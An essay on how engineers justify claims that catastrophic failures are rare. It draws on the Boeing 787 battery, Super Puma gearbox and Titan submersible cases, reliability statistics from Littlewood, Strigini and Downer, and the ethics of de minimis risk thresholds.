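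*Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, examines how Boeing tried to show that the batteries were safe. Boeing concluded that only overcharging could make a cell vent with fire, and required protections that would make overcharging rarer than once in a billion flight hours. It assumed that a short circuit inside a cell would make only that cell vent, without fire. It estimated that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours.

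That estimate was based on about 14,000 industrial cells made by GS Yuasa, the battery's manufacturer, none of which had failed. The sample may have been large enough. If all those cells had run continuously for four years, they would have accumulated as many cell-hours as a 787 fleet flying for about 30 million hours, and no failures in that time would roughly support a rate of 1 in 10 million. But the industrial cells were not exposed to the altitude changes that an aircraft battery is, and the NTSB found no documented comparison of how the two kinds of battery were used.

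The belief that one cell's failure would not spread to the others had even less support. In November 2006, GS Yuasa drove a steel nail into one cell of a battery, and the neighbouring cells got warmer but did not vent. It ran this test once, on a pre-production battery without the aircraft's electrical grounding, at a temperature well below the operating maximum of 70°C. When investigators later repeated the test at 70°C, every cell overheated.

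Boeing and its suppliers had two warnings during development. In the same month as the nail test, a battery caught fire at the company developing the charger, probably because of an internal short circuit followed by overcharging. In July 2009, only one cell vented during a test of the electrical system. The suppliers redesigned the battery both times, mainly to improve its protection against faulty charging, but nobody revisited the assumption that a short circuit would affect only one cell. The NTSB thought that the 2009 result should not have counted as confirmation of that assumption, because the test had not been designed to find out whether overheating would spread.

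On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later, a battery on an All Nippon Airways 787 vented in flight and the pilots made an emergency landing in Japan. The whole fleet had flown for less than 52,000 hours. At Boeing's estimated rate, the expected number of such events was at most $\lambda = 0.0052$, and the chance of two or more was

$$1 - e^{-\lambda}(1 + \lambda) \approx \frac{\lambda^2}{2} \approx 0.000014,$$

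or about 1 in 74,000. Either Boeing had been extraordinarily unlucky or the estimate was badly wrong.

The NTSB found that a short circuit inside one cell of the Boston battery had started the fire, but could not determine what caused the short circuit. One possible cause was a manufacturing defect, since GS Yuasa's process could leave wrinkles and metal debris in the cells and its scans could not reliably detect them. The FAA had never audited the factory before the fire. It had not classed the battery as critical because other equipment could do the battery's job if it stopped working, but that equipment did nothing to reduce the danger from a battery fire.

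The FAA grounded the American fleet in January and let it return to service from April, with the cause still unknown. Boeing had improved the insulation between cells and tightened the charging limits. It had also put each battery in a sealed steel enclosure, with a duct to carry heat and smoke out of the aircraft. The enclosure went beyond what the special conditions required. It should work whatever made a cell fail, so Boeing did not have to explain the failure before the aircraft could fly again.

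### The Super Puma's gearbox

A helicopter has no spare main rotor, so manufacturers have to rely on controls on critical parts to prevent its loss. On 29 April 2016, the rotor came off an EC225 LP, a helicopter in the Super Puma family, as it carried offshore workers back to the Norwegian coast. All 13 people on board died. Norway's accident investigators traced the failure to one of the planet gears, the small gears that circle a central one inside the gearbox. A crack had started at a tiny pit on the gear's surface and grown beneath the surface until the gear broke.

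A planet gear had also broken in a closely related Super Puma off Scotland in April 2009, killing 16 people. A magnetic detector had picked up a metal particle about a week earlier, but maintenance staff did not trace it to the failing gear. Much of the effort to prevent another accident then went into detecting and interpreting such particles. This relied on a failing gear shedding enough metal, early enough, for somebody to act.

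In 2016 the crack shed very little metal as it grew, and neither the particle detectors nor the vibration monitoring gave a useful warning. The monitoring could have missed this kind of crack even while working as designed. The Norwegian investigators also found that few of these gears had stayed in service for their full permitted life. The manufacturer, Airbus Helicopters, did not routinely analyse the gears that operators rejected, so it missed a chance to learn how they were actually ageing.

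Afterwards, Airbus Helicopters withdrew one of the two types of planet gear, shortened the life of the other, and required more frequent checks for particles. These changes made a gear less likely to break, but they would not keep the rotor on if one did.

### The Titan submersible

The Titan submersible took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down. Its operator, OceanGate, had built the main part of the hull from carbon fibre, which engineers had rarely used for crewed vessels at such depths. No independent classification society had certified the vessel.

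OceanGate relied partly on sensors that recorded sounds and strain in the hull, which it argued would warn the pilot of damage. A warning would have to come very early to be useful, because a hull can collapse in a fraction of a second and the ascent takes hours. In 2018, OceanGate dismissed its director of marine operations after he raised concerns about the hull. An earlier carbon-fibre hull cracked after test dives, and the company replaced it with another of the same general design.

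People aboard OceanGate's submersible Titan heard a loud bang as it returned from a dive in July 2022, and the strain readings changed on later dives. OceanGate kept using the vessel and then stored it outdoors over a Canadian winter. On 18 June 2023 it imploded, killing all five people on board, and OceanGate stopped operating soon after. The NTSB concluded in 2025 that the hull had flaws from manufacture, that OceanGate had not tested it enough to know its real strength, and that the company had misread sensor data showing damage. The US Coast Guard's investigators, who also reported in 2025, recommended stricter rules for submersibles.

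The Titan's sensors recorded signs of damage, unlike the monitoring on the 2016 Super Puma, which missed the crack. But OceanGate had not decided what reading would require it to stop diving, and the people judging the readings wanted to continue.

### What four failures can and cannot prove

These cases cannot show how often it is a mistake to rely on a failure not occurring, because this section includes only cases in which the failure occurred. When a reactor vessel lasts 40 years without bursting, no commission examines the argument that it would not burst. Hot gas also regularly got through the putty in the joints of the Titan III's test motors, yet more than a thousand Titan III joints flew without a failure. An engineer who had seen only those test results might have written a warning as strong as those in the Marshall memos.

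Warnings look clearer after an accident than before it. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) describes a long tradition, beginning with the sociologist Barry Turner, of treating accidents as failures to act on available warnings. Downer argues that some accidents happen instead because engineers held a belief that was logical and well supported but false. He calls these "epistemic accidents", and expects them to be more common in innovative systems and to recur until somebody corrects the belief.

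The 2009 Super Puma accident may partly fit this description, and Downer's account predicts recurrences like the second broken gear. Challenger fits it badly, because NASA's engineers had identified the fault nine years earlier. The 787 is in between. Nobody knew that one cell would set off the others, but one test under mild conditions was weak evidence that it wouldn't.

Four cases cannot give a failure rate, but they show how an argument can go wrong, and some of the mistakes recur. NASA and Boeing both relied on the good record of something similar, and the differences turned out to matter. NASA, Boeing's suppliers and OceanGate all saw early damage and found a reason to continue. For NASA and Boeing's suppliers, the reason was a repair or an explanation that addressed the latest incident but not the main assumption. This is easy to do because each incident does have its own cause.

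A near miss is especially hard to interpret when a backup has just worked. In April 1985, the first O-ring failed completely but the second held, which someone could read as proof that the joint had a backup after all. The first O-ring's failure should have counted for more, because NASA had been discounting the possibility of that failure and had already classified the second O-ring as unreliable.

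### Whether the remedy was a better argument or a new defence

| Case | What people relied on | Main changes afterwards | Did these add a defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | O-rings that would seal despite damage | Joint that opens less, third O-ring, heaters | Partly |
| Boeing 787 | One failing cell not setting off the others | Better insulation, steel enclosure and vent | Yes |
| Super Puma | Gears that would last, or give warning | One gear type withdrawn, shorter life, more checks | No |
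| Titan submersible | A hull that would hold, or give warning | Operations ended, stricter rules proposed | No |

Only Boeing clearly added a defence that would limit the harm if the same failure happened again. NASA did so in part, since the third O-ring was another backup, but the metal lip and the heaters only made a leak less likely. Airbus Helicopters had no practical way to protect a helicopter from losing its rotor, so it could only reduce the chance of a broken gear. These differences depended mostly on what engineers knew how to build. They added a defence where they could, which took Boeing about three months.

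A defence added in case a failure occurs needs its own justification. Airlines relied on routine inspections of their aircraft, believing that cracks would grow slowly enough for somebody to find them. Boeing had also divided the skin of its older 737 into small panels with reinforcing straps, so that a tear would open only one panel. It had allowed for a tear across two panels, about the worst it expected from a broken engine blade. In 1988, about 5.5 metres of the fuselage tore away from an Aloha Airlines 737 in flight, after corrosion and fatigue had weakened the skin. The pilots landed the plane, but a flight attendant died. Downer regards the failure of the panels as arguably the most important cause of the accident.

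The argument for the 787's enclosure is easier to check than the one it replaced, because engineers can make a whole battery overheat inside the enclosure and see whether the heat and smoke stay out of the aircraft. Checking the earlier argument would have required watching a battery for 10 million flight hours, which nobody could have done before the aircraft entered service.

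## Can anyone know that a failure is rare enough?

Testing alone supports only modest claims about how rarely something fails. To support a stronger claim, an operator needs other evidence, such as the record of similar systems or an understanding of how the system works, and must also consider how likely the whole argument is to be wrong.

### What a run without failures shows

Suppose a system fails each test with probability $p$, independently of the other tests. The chance that it passes $n$ tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that fits reasonably well with a perfect record, set this chance to 5%:

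$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. So if a system passes 3,000 tests without failing, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that it fails no more than about 1 time in 1,000. A system that failed more often would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. If the system fails once in $n$ tests, the upper limit on its failure rate rises to about $4.7/n$.

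The rule works for hours or years as well as for tests, and for an AI model as well as for a valve. It quickly becomes impossible to satisfy:

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free experience needed | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands | Three weeks, at one test a minute |
| 1 in 10 million a year | 30 million years | 75,000 years with 400 reactors |
| 1 in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours | About 340,000 years with one aircraft flying nonstop |

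Even a large fleet does not accumulate enough hours. The 1,000 aircraft in the earlier example fly 75 million hours over their working lives. If a certain failure never happened in that time, the record would show only that its rate was below about 1 in 25 million hours, which is 40 times the rate the aviation criterion allows.

For reactors the gap is much wider. Roughly 400 were in operation in 2011 (Downer, 2017, *The Aviation Paradox*). If 400 reactors each ran for 50 years without a burst vessel, they would accumulate 20,000 reactor-years, and the rule would give an upper limit on the failure rate of 3/20,000, or about 1 in 7,000 a year. That is 1,500 to 15,000 times higher than the lowest rates that ONR finds plausible for a vessel, which are between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million a year. The rest of the case has to come from the steel, the inspections and the analysis.

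The rule also assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that the tests resemble real use. GS Yuasa's 14,000 industrial cells had a long enough record for Boeing's purposes, but that record came from use on the ground.

A Bayesian calculation, which starts from what an engineer believed before the test, gives a similar answer. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, consider an engineer who begins with no view about the failure rate. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another $t$ hours is

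$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

If $t$ equals $t_0$, this probability is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore gives only even odds of another thousand, and an engineer who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must first observe a billion hours without failure.

If an engineer starts with a strong belief that the system is reliable, the test adds very little to it. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, each hour of successful testing adds an hour to the median time to failure. So an engineer who wants a median of a million hours after testing for 1,000 must have already believed in a median of 999,000 hours.

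### Attempts to get round the limit

In the early 1990s, software was taking over control of aircraft and trains, and engineers hoped that other methods could support claims that testing could not. Littlewood and Strigini examined these methods in a 1993 paper. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, did the same that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Both papers conclude that the methods fall well short of supporting such claims.

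One idea was to estimate a program's reliability by extrapolating from bug fixing. Programmers test the program until it fails, fix the bug, test again, and use the trend to predict how reliable the final version is. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. They fitted a line to the trend and extended it to the point where the program would have a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to get there, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs in the experiment, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

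Frequent bugs show up early in testing, and rare ones are left. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command-and-control system whose average time between failures grew less than fourfold while total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Another idea was to have several teams write the same program separately and use the majority answer. Suppose each of three versions gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. If they fail independently, two will be wrong together about 3 times in a trillion runs, and a system that runs once a second will fail about once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

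John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently by running 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle correctly, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail.

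That experiment could refute independence because the programs failed fairly often, but an experiment on very reliable programs couldn't confirm it. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably include no joint failures, and an engineer might conclude that the versions were independent even if they were far from independent.

A developer's good record doesn't help much either. Suppose a method of writing software has succeeded in all $n$ projects so far, and nobody had a view beforehand about how often it works. Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds next time at

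$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

If all ten of a developer's earlier products were reliable enough, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next one is not. In practice the chance may be higher, because the next project is never quite like the earlier ones and developers rarely know whether their earlier products were reliable enough.

A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification avoids some of these problems, but people make mistakes in proofs. A proof is also about a description of the program and its surroundings, so a program with a correct proof can still fail if the description leaves out something that matters.

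Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining several kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim than any one kind alone, but not one strong enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude. They recommend designing the wider system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. British nuclear guidance at the time followed this approach. It didn't allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed, a rate that testing can demonstrate.

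In the short article *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, written about 20 years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found this message still valid. Computers had become fast and cheap enough to run far more simulated tests, but engineers had to worry more about whether the simulation was faithful and whether the software that checked the results was correct. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system for a proposed British EPR was allowed to fail at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for Sizewell B. Littlewood and Strigini also explained that the limit on what anyone can show depends on the system and the available evidence, correcting a common misreading that they had set a fixed limit.

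### The chance that a component is perfect

Software, unlike steel, does not wear out, so a program with no faults will never fail if its specification is right. Careful development and proof aim to remove every fault, so they are better evidence that a program has none than that it fails at a particular low rate.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) turns this into a calculation. If $q$ is the probability that the program is free of faults, and a faulty program fails with probability $p_f$ on each demand, the chance of surviving $n$ demands is

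$$q + (1-q)(1-p_f)^n.$$

This never falls below $q$, however large $n$ becomes. Suppose two engineers are assessing a system that has to respond to 100,000 demands. One knows that it fails on exactly 1 demand in 10,000, and so expects about ten failures and has almost no chance of seeing none. The other is 99% confident that it never fails and knows nothing else about it, but can still give it at least a 99% chance of handling every demand without failure.

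Under this reasoning, a longer run of passed tests can also lower confidence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives a case where confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero as passes accumulate. The engineer in this case makes the most cautious assumptions and suspects that the tests may not be independent. A very long run of passes gradually strengthens that suspicion, because tests that each merely repeated the one before would produce the same run. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if the system might be perfect, confidence instead levels off, at a height that depends on how likely perfection was to begin with.

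The best-known use of the idea involves a second system. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a pair such as two ways of shutting down a reactor. Channel A is an ordinary, complicated program. Channel B does much less and is so simple that it might be perfect. An engineer can't multiply the two failure rates, because demands that defeat A may also be hard for B. But whether B is perfect does not vary from one demand to the next. If the engineer pessimistically assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, then, as Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, restate the result,

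$$P(\text{both fail}) \le P(\text{A fails}) \times P(\text{B is not perfect}).$$

If A fails 1 time in 10,000 and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, both fail together at most once in a million demands. An engineer could support the figure for A with about 30,000 tests. The figure for B is a judgement, and the engineer's doubts about the two channels may be linked, for instance because both teams worked from the same specification. Littlewood and Rushby describe a cautious way to allow for this.

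This works well for a system with a backup, but an operator who discounts a failure has no backup. Without one, the chance of eventual disaster may be as high as the chance that the system is imperfect, so being 99% sure that it is perfect is not enough if failure would be catastrophic. Even that confidence is hard to justify for a complicated system. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought no problem was yet small and well understood enough for a proof to give practically complete assurance. In 2011, they complained that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

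### Why airliners are reliable anyway

Very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate, yet regulators approve new airliner designs based on claims of one failure in a billion hours. Airliners have since flown long enough to show that these claims were about right. Downer calls this the aviation paradox.

He argues that the official method should not work. Since nobody can test a whole aircraft for long enough, engineers test the parts and use a model of the design, especially its backups, to calculate the reliability of the whole. Both steps depend on judgements about what matters. For example, regulators check that an engine can survive a bird strike by firing dead birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds, because thawed ones have lost moisture, but experts still argue about the species, the number of birds and the speed. A test might differ from reality in endless ways,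 and there is no rigorous method of finding the ones that matter.

Models have the same weakness. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a Boeing 747 that lost power in all four engines over the Indian Ocean in 1982, after flying through volcanic ash. The aviation industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of one as a faulty instrument. In 1989, the tail engine of a DC-10 exploded and fragments cut all three hydraulic systems, leaving the pilots with almost no control. Aviation experts had ruled this out in the same words that the FAA uses in its test for discounting a failure.

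Small errors of this kind matter little in most engineering. Downer quotes the historian Edward Constant's reply to sceptics, that "most of our stuff works most of the time", and agrees that it has force. But an engineer who claims one failure in a billion hours needs tests and models that are almost free of error, because a mistake that causes one failure in a million hours makes the actual failure rate a thousand times higher than claimed.

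Downer's explanation is that aviation regulators do not really depend on the tests and models. They mostly look at how earlier aircraft have performed, check that the new one is not very different, and expect similar results. This works because of three things that support one another:

- Airliners fly so many hours that even rare faults eventually appear.
- Investigators go to great lengths to find the cause of each accident, and designers make specific changes in response. Airliner windows are rounded because two Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954, after cracks had started at the corners of square ones that had passed their pressure tests.
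- Manufacturers change the basic design very slowly, so that old lessons still apply. Fly-by-wire controls and composite materials promised large savings in fuel, but airliner manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used them for decades.

Concorde is Downer's main evidence that an aircraft without these advantages would be less safe. It had a new wing shape, unusual alloys and a much higher cruising altitude, and only 14 entered service. It made about 50,000 flights in 27 years and had one fatal crash, in 2000. By the $3/n$ rule, even 50,000 flights with no crash would have shown only that the risk was below about 1 in 17,000 per flight, though many people remember Concorde's safety record as good.

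Concorde was probably less safe than ordinary airliners, although its one crash in 50,000 flights could have been bad luck. Downer cites an estimate that someone who took a random flight every day would need 19,000 years to have an even chance of dying in a crash, which implies a risk of about 1 in 10 million per flight. At that level of risk, Concorde would have had only about a 1 in 200 chance of crashing in 50,000 flights. A single crash cannot show how much less safe Concorde was, or that its novel design was the reason.

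Reactors lack the same advantages. There are few of them, they come in several types and generations, and builders adapt each one to its site. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts pointed out that those designs had little bearing on reactors elsewhere. Downer replies that if so, the good record of other designs has little bearing either. He cites estimates that serious meltdowns have occurred about once every 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years, far more often than official assessments predicted. He concludes that nobody can know the chance of a meltdown objectively and that it is probably higher than assessments suggest, so governments should study the consequences and prepare for them. His later book, *Rational Accidents* (2024), extends the argument to technologies such as deep-sea drilling platforms.

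### What engineers can learn without waiting

Downer's argument is convincing for whole aircraft and whole reactors, where many interactions can produce a surprise, but weaker for a single part whose ways of failing engineers understand well. Littlewood and Strigini, who are as sceptical as Downer about software, explain why a mechanical engineer can often know more. A steel part responds smoothly to load. If it survives twice the load it will meet in service, it should survive the ordinary load too, and an engineer can build in a margin for whatever the theory leaves out. But a program may handle two values correctly and fail on a value between them, so passing a harder test is little evidence that it will pass an easier one.

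With a margin, a modest number of tests can support a claim about very rare failures. Suppose that tests on a few hundred parts show an average strength of 200 units, with a standard deviation of 15, and that the load in service never exceeds 110. A part would have to be six standard deviations weaker than average to break. If strength follows a normal distribution, only about 1 part in a billion is that weak.

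The calculation is only valid if every part comes from the population that the engineer tested. If a factory error halves the strength of 1 part in 10,000, those parts will break under a load of 110, and the true failure rate will be about 100,000 times the calculated one. A few hundred tests would probably include no such part. EDF had this problem with the steam-line welds at Flamanville, because the samples it relied on came from a different process than the welds in the reactor. Engineers who understand the mechanism therefore need to find out whether each part is what they think it is, rather than how often parts break. That is usually easier, because they can inspect the part and check the records of how it was made.

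Keeping changes to a proven design small also helps, though less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini point out that strengthening one part of a structure can shift strain to another part that wasn't designed to bear it. Downer's account of slow change also faces a difficulty, because some researchers report that aviation engineers saw the move to composite airframes as a radical innovation. If the engineers were right, manufacturers can sometimes make a large change safely, perhaps because they understand the material. Downer answers that decades of military use had made composites familiar. But military aircraft are far less reliable than airliners, so their record can show how a material behaves without establishing that it will fail only once in a billion hours.

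### When the argument may be wrong

Every method so far gives a probability that holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include the chance that it isn't. Let $X$ be the disaster and $A$ the event that the argument is sound. Then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

A safety analysis provides only $P(X \mid A)$. Suppose it gives a chance of 1 in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Then

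$$P(X) = 10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}.$$

The risk is about a thousand times higher than the analysis claimed, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake in the analysis. Refining the calculation until it gave 1 in a trillion would barely lower the risk.

The chance that an argument has a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers don't need retracting. Hospital staff, who have good reason to be careful, get doses wrong about 1 or 2% of the time. Ord and colleagues suggest separately estimating the chances that the underlying theory is adequate, that the model built from it is adequate, and that the calculation is correct, then multiplying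 them. If those chances are 99.9%, 98% and 99%, for example, the argument has about a 3% chance of being flawed.

Doubt about the argument behind a very low risk estimate pushes the overall figure up. If the estimate is 1 in a billion, almost any other value is higher, whereas with a moderate estimate the true risk could just as well be lower. *Probing the Improbable* applies the method to fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$, but no human argument is reliable enough to support a figure that low, whatever the real risk was.

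The least certain term in the formula is $P(X \mid \text{not } A)$. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so this term depends on what an engineer would believe without the argument. For a reactor vessel, there is something to fall back on: conventional pressure vessels fail about once in 100,000 years. Suppose that an operator claims a rate of 1 in 10 million a year, and that the special case for the vessel has a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, in which event the vessel is no better than a conventional one. The overall rate is

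$$0.99 \times 10^{-7} + 0.01 \times 10^{-5} \approx 2 \times 10^{-7}.$$

This is only double the claimed rate. If the operator claimed 1 in a billion, the overall rate would still be about 1 in 10 million, so a claim 100 times stronger would only halve the risk. This is a good reason for a regulator to set a limit on how low a rate it will believe.

A new kind of technology may have no track record to rely on. If the argument that disaster is unlikely has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, and disaster would then have a 1 in 10 chance of happening, the overall risk is at least 1 in 1,000, however low the estimated risk is.

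### Reducing the doubt

Ord and colleagues think a second, independent argument can help, because it reduces the chance that every argument is wrong. In their example, a second argument that also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed would cut the chance that both are flawed to 1 in a million. The risk from mistakes would then fall from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion. A mistake shared by both arguments would undo much of this gain, as it would with the legs of a nuclear safety case.

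A weaker claim can also help if it rests on different evidence. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner types have a risk of 1 in 10 million per flight and the other 10% turn out to have a risk of 1 in 100. A passenger on a new type then faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000. If the manufacturer can also show, on separate grounds, that the risk is no more than 1 in 10,000 even if its main claim is wrong, the passenger's risk falls to about 1 in 100,000. This backup claim would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain, but regulators like to see such material, and Strigini argues that they are right to.

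Experience reduces the doubt further. A type with a risk of 1 in 100 per flight would almost certainly crash within 1,000 flights. If Strigini's new type completes 1,000 flights safely, the risk on the next one falls to about 1 in 7 million, close to what the manufacturer claimed. A short record can therefore rule out a disastrously wrong argument, even though it can't confirm the manufacturer's claim. It is much less useful for ruling out a moderate error, because if the bad types had a risk of 1 in 100,000, 1,000 safe flights would barely change the odds.

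*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a way of using this for self-driving vehicles, called "confidence bootstrapping", in which the operator deploys in stages, limiting the risk at first and relying on safe operation to tighten its predictions. But somebody has to bear the risk while the evidence comes in. With Strigini's numbers, there is nearly a 10% chance that the new airliner crashes in its first 500 flights. An industry can recover from the loss of one aircraft and learn from it, as aviation has done many times. If the first failure would be a catastrophe on a much larger scale, the operator needs most of its confidence before it starts deploying.

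## Is it ethical to act as if an unlikely disaster will not happen?

Suppose an operator has good reason to be confident that a failure is very unlikely. It still has to decide whether to run the system with no defence behind it, and the people who would die in a disaster are mostly not the people who decide. The argument for going ahead has roughly this form:

1. The failure is improbable enough to ignore.
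2. The operator has no better option.
3. The benefits of running the system are large.
4. The operator treats the people exposed to the failure fairly.
5. Therefore the operator may act as if the failure will not happen.

These premises are not fully consistent. Nobody needs a large benefit to justify sitting under a ceiling that a meteorite might hit, because the risk is too small to think about. An operator who needs the premise about benefits is weighing the risk of failure rather than ignoring it. Weighing the risk is easier to defend, but it requires an estimate of how likely the failure is and how much harm it would do.

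### Treating a small probability as zero

The idea that people may treat a very small probability as zero is about three centuries old. In a book published in 1713, the Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli called something "morally certain" if its probability was so close to 1 that the difference did not matter in practice, and gave 999 in 1,000 as an example. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring anything less likely than 1 in 10,000. This was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the next day, and such men did not worry about it.

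Cournot's principle holds that an event with a very small probability, picked out in advance, will not happen. Statisticians need something like this to test a probability against experience. On Boeing's figures, for example, the two early battery failures on the 787 were so improbable that it made more sense to reject the figures than to blame bad luck. The event must be picked out in advance because any particular sequence of 30 coin tosses has a chance of about 1 in a billion, yet one such sequence occurs whenever somebody tosses a coin 30 times.

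People can use these rules to decide what to expect, but the rules don't account for how bad it would be to be wrong. Buffon's limit of 1 in 10,000 may be reasonable for one man's worries about tomorrow, but it would be absurd for aviation. Airlines make roughly 100,000 flights a day, so if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing, about ten would crash every day.

Risk regulators have a modern version, the *de minimis* principle, which lets a decision-maker ignore a sufficiently small risk or treat it very differently from other risks. The philosopher Martin Peterson examined ways of setting the threshold in 2002. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, review his analysis before attacking the principle itself. Peterson rejected three proposals:

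- **A fixed number, such as 1 in a million.** Any such number is arbitrary. It is hard to see why someone should ignore a risk of exactly 1 in a million but not one that is 0.001% larger.
- **Any risk whose effects nobody could later detect.** Suppose a substance kills 5 of every 1,000 people exposed to it. If nobody otherwise dies of the same disease, investigators can identify the victims. If 100 would have died of it anyway, the extra five disappear among random variations of nine or ten either way. The substance is equally dangerous in both cases.
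- **Any risk no greater than the natural risk of the same kind.** Some natural risks are serious, such as radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. Other risks have no natural counterpart.

Peterson concluded that the limit exists but is vague, like the word "tall". People may disagree about 1 in a million, but he thought nobody doubted that a lifetime risk of 1 in a trillion was negligible.

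Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that even this depends on how many people face the risk. In an imaginary population of $10^{20}$, a lifetime risk of 1 in a trillion would kill 100 million people. Even in the real population of 8 billion, a lifetime risk of 1 in a million would kill about 8,000. A sensible threshold therefore has to vary with the context, which somebody has to choose.

### How splitting a risk defeats a threshold

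Suppose that a regulator lets operators ignore any risk below 1 in a million a year, without specifying what counts as one risk. A plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster that would kill 500 of the 100,000 people who live nearby. The operator can describe this risk in several ways:

| What the operator counts as one risk | Chance | May the operator ignore it? |
|---|---|---|
| A disaster at the plant | 1 in 10,000 a year | No |
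| A disaster caused by one of 1,000 similar welds | 1 in 10 million a year | Yes |
| The death of one particular resident | 1 in 2 million a year | Yes |

The plant is the same in every row. If the operator ignores each weld, it has ignored the whole danger, because

$$1 - \left(1 - 10^{-7}\right)^{1{,}000} \approx 10^{-4}.$$

An operator could do this innocently, because engineers often analyse one part at a time and regulators have reasons to ask about the risk to an individual.

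Lundgren and Stefánsson present a dilemma about whether to apply the threshold locally or globally. If, in each of 10,000 towns, a chemical has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing one person, and each town council regards that risk as negligible, all of them will approve the chemical, and about ten people will probably die. The chance that nobody dies is only about 1 in 22,000. A principle meant for risks that will make no difference should not lead people to ignore a death that is almost certain.

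The alternative is to apply the threshold to the whole population over time. A regulator would then have to consider this chemical and the others that companies are likely to introduce later, and nobody can do that calculation. Because this version requires people to analyse everything, it loses the principle's main practical attraction, which was that they would not have to analyse small risks.

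Risk analysts noticed the difficulty much earlier. In *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management*, Mumpower (1986) thought that a *de minimis* threshold would usually be helpful or harmless, but that people's actual risk could sometimes be far above the stated level. *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, from about the same time, likewise says that a definition of *de minimis* risk should allow for several simultaneous sources of risk.

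Regulators can partly solve this by limiting the total risk and dividing that limit among the possible failures, as aviation regulators did to arrive at 1 in a billion. An operator then gains nothing by describing its plant as 1,000 separate welds. However, the limit covers only the risks included in the total, and nobody adds up the risks from every operator in every industry. This approach also requires engineers to count small risks, such as the failure of a single weld, rather than ignore them.

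Two risk researchers, Aven and Seif, defend the principle as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice", according to *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022). That may be true of a rule of thumb for deciding which hazards to study first. It is much less plausible for a disaster, because a threshold based on probability alone treats a broken window and an equally likely burst reactor vessel the same way. Some versions avoid this problem by using expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity, but an operator can divide expected harm into pieces below the threshold just as easily.

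### Ignoring a risk that is cheap to remove

Lundgren and Stefánsson also object to rules that ignore small risks completely. In their example, a committee is choosing between two playground paints that are identical except that one slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a very rare condition. Under a rule that ignores this risk, the paints are equally good. But the committee should obviously prefer the safer paint, because it is just as good if no such child ever visits and better if one does.

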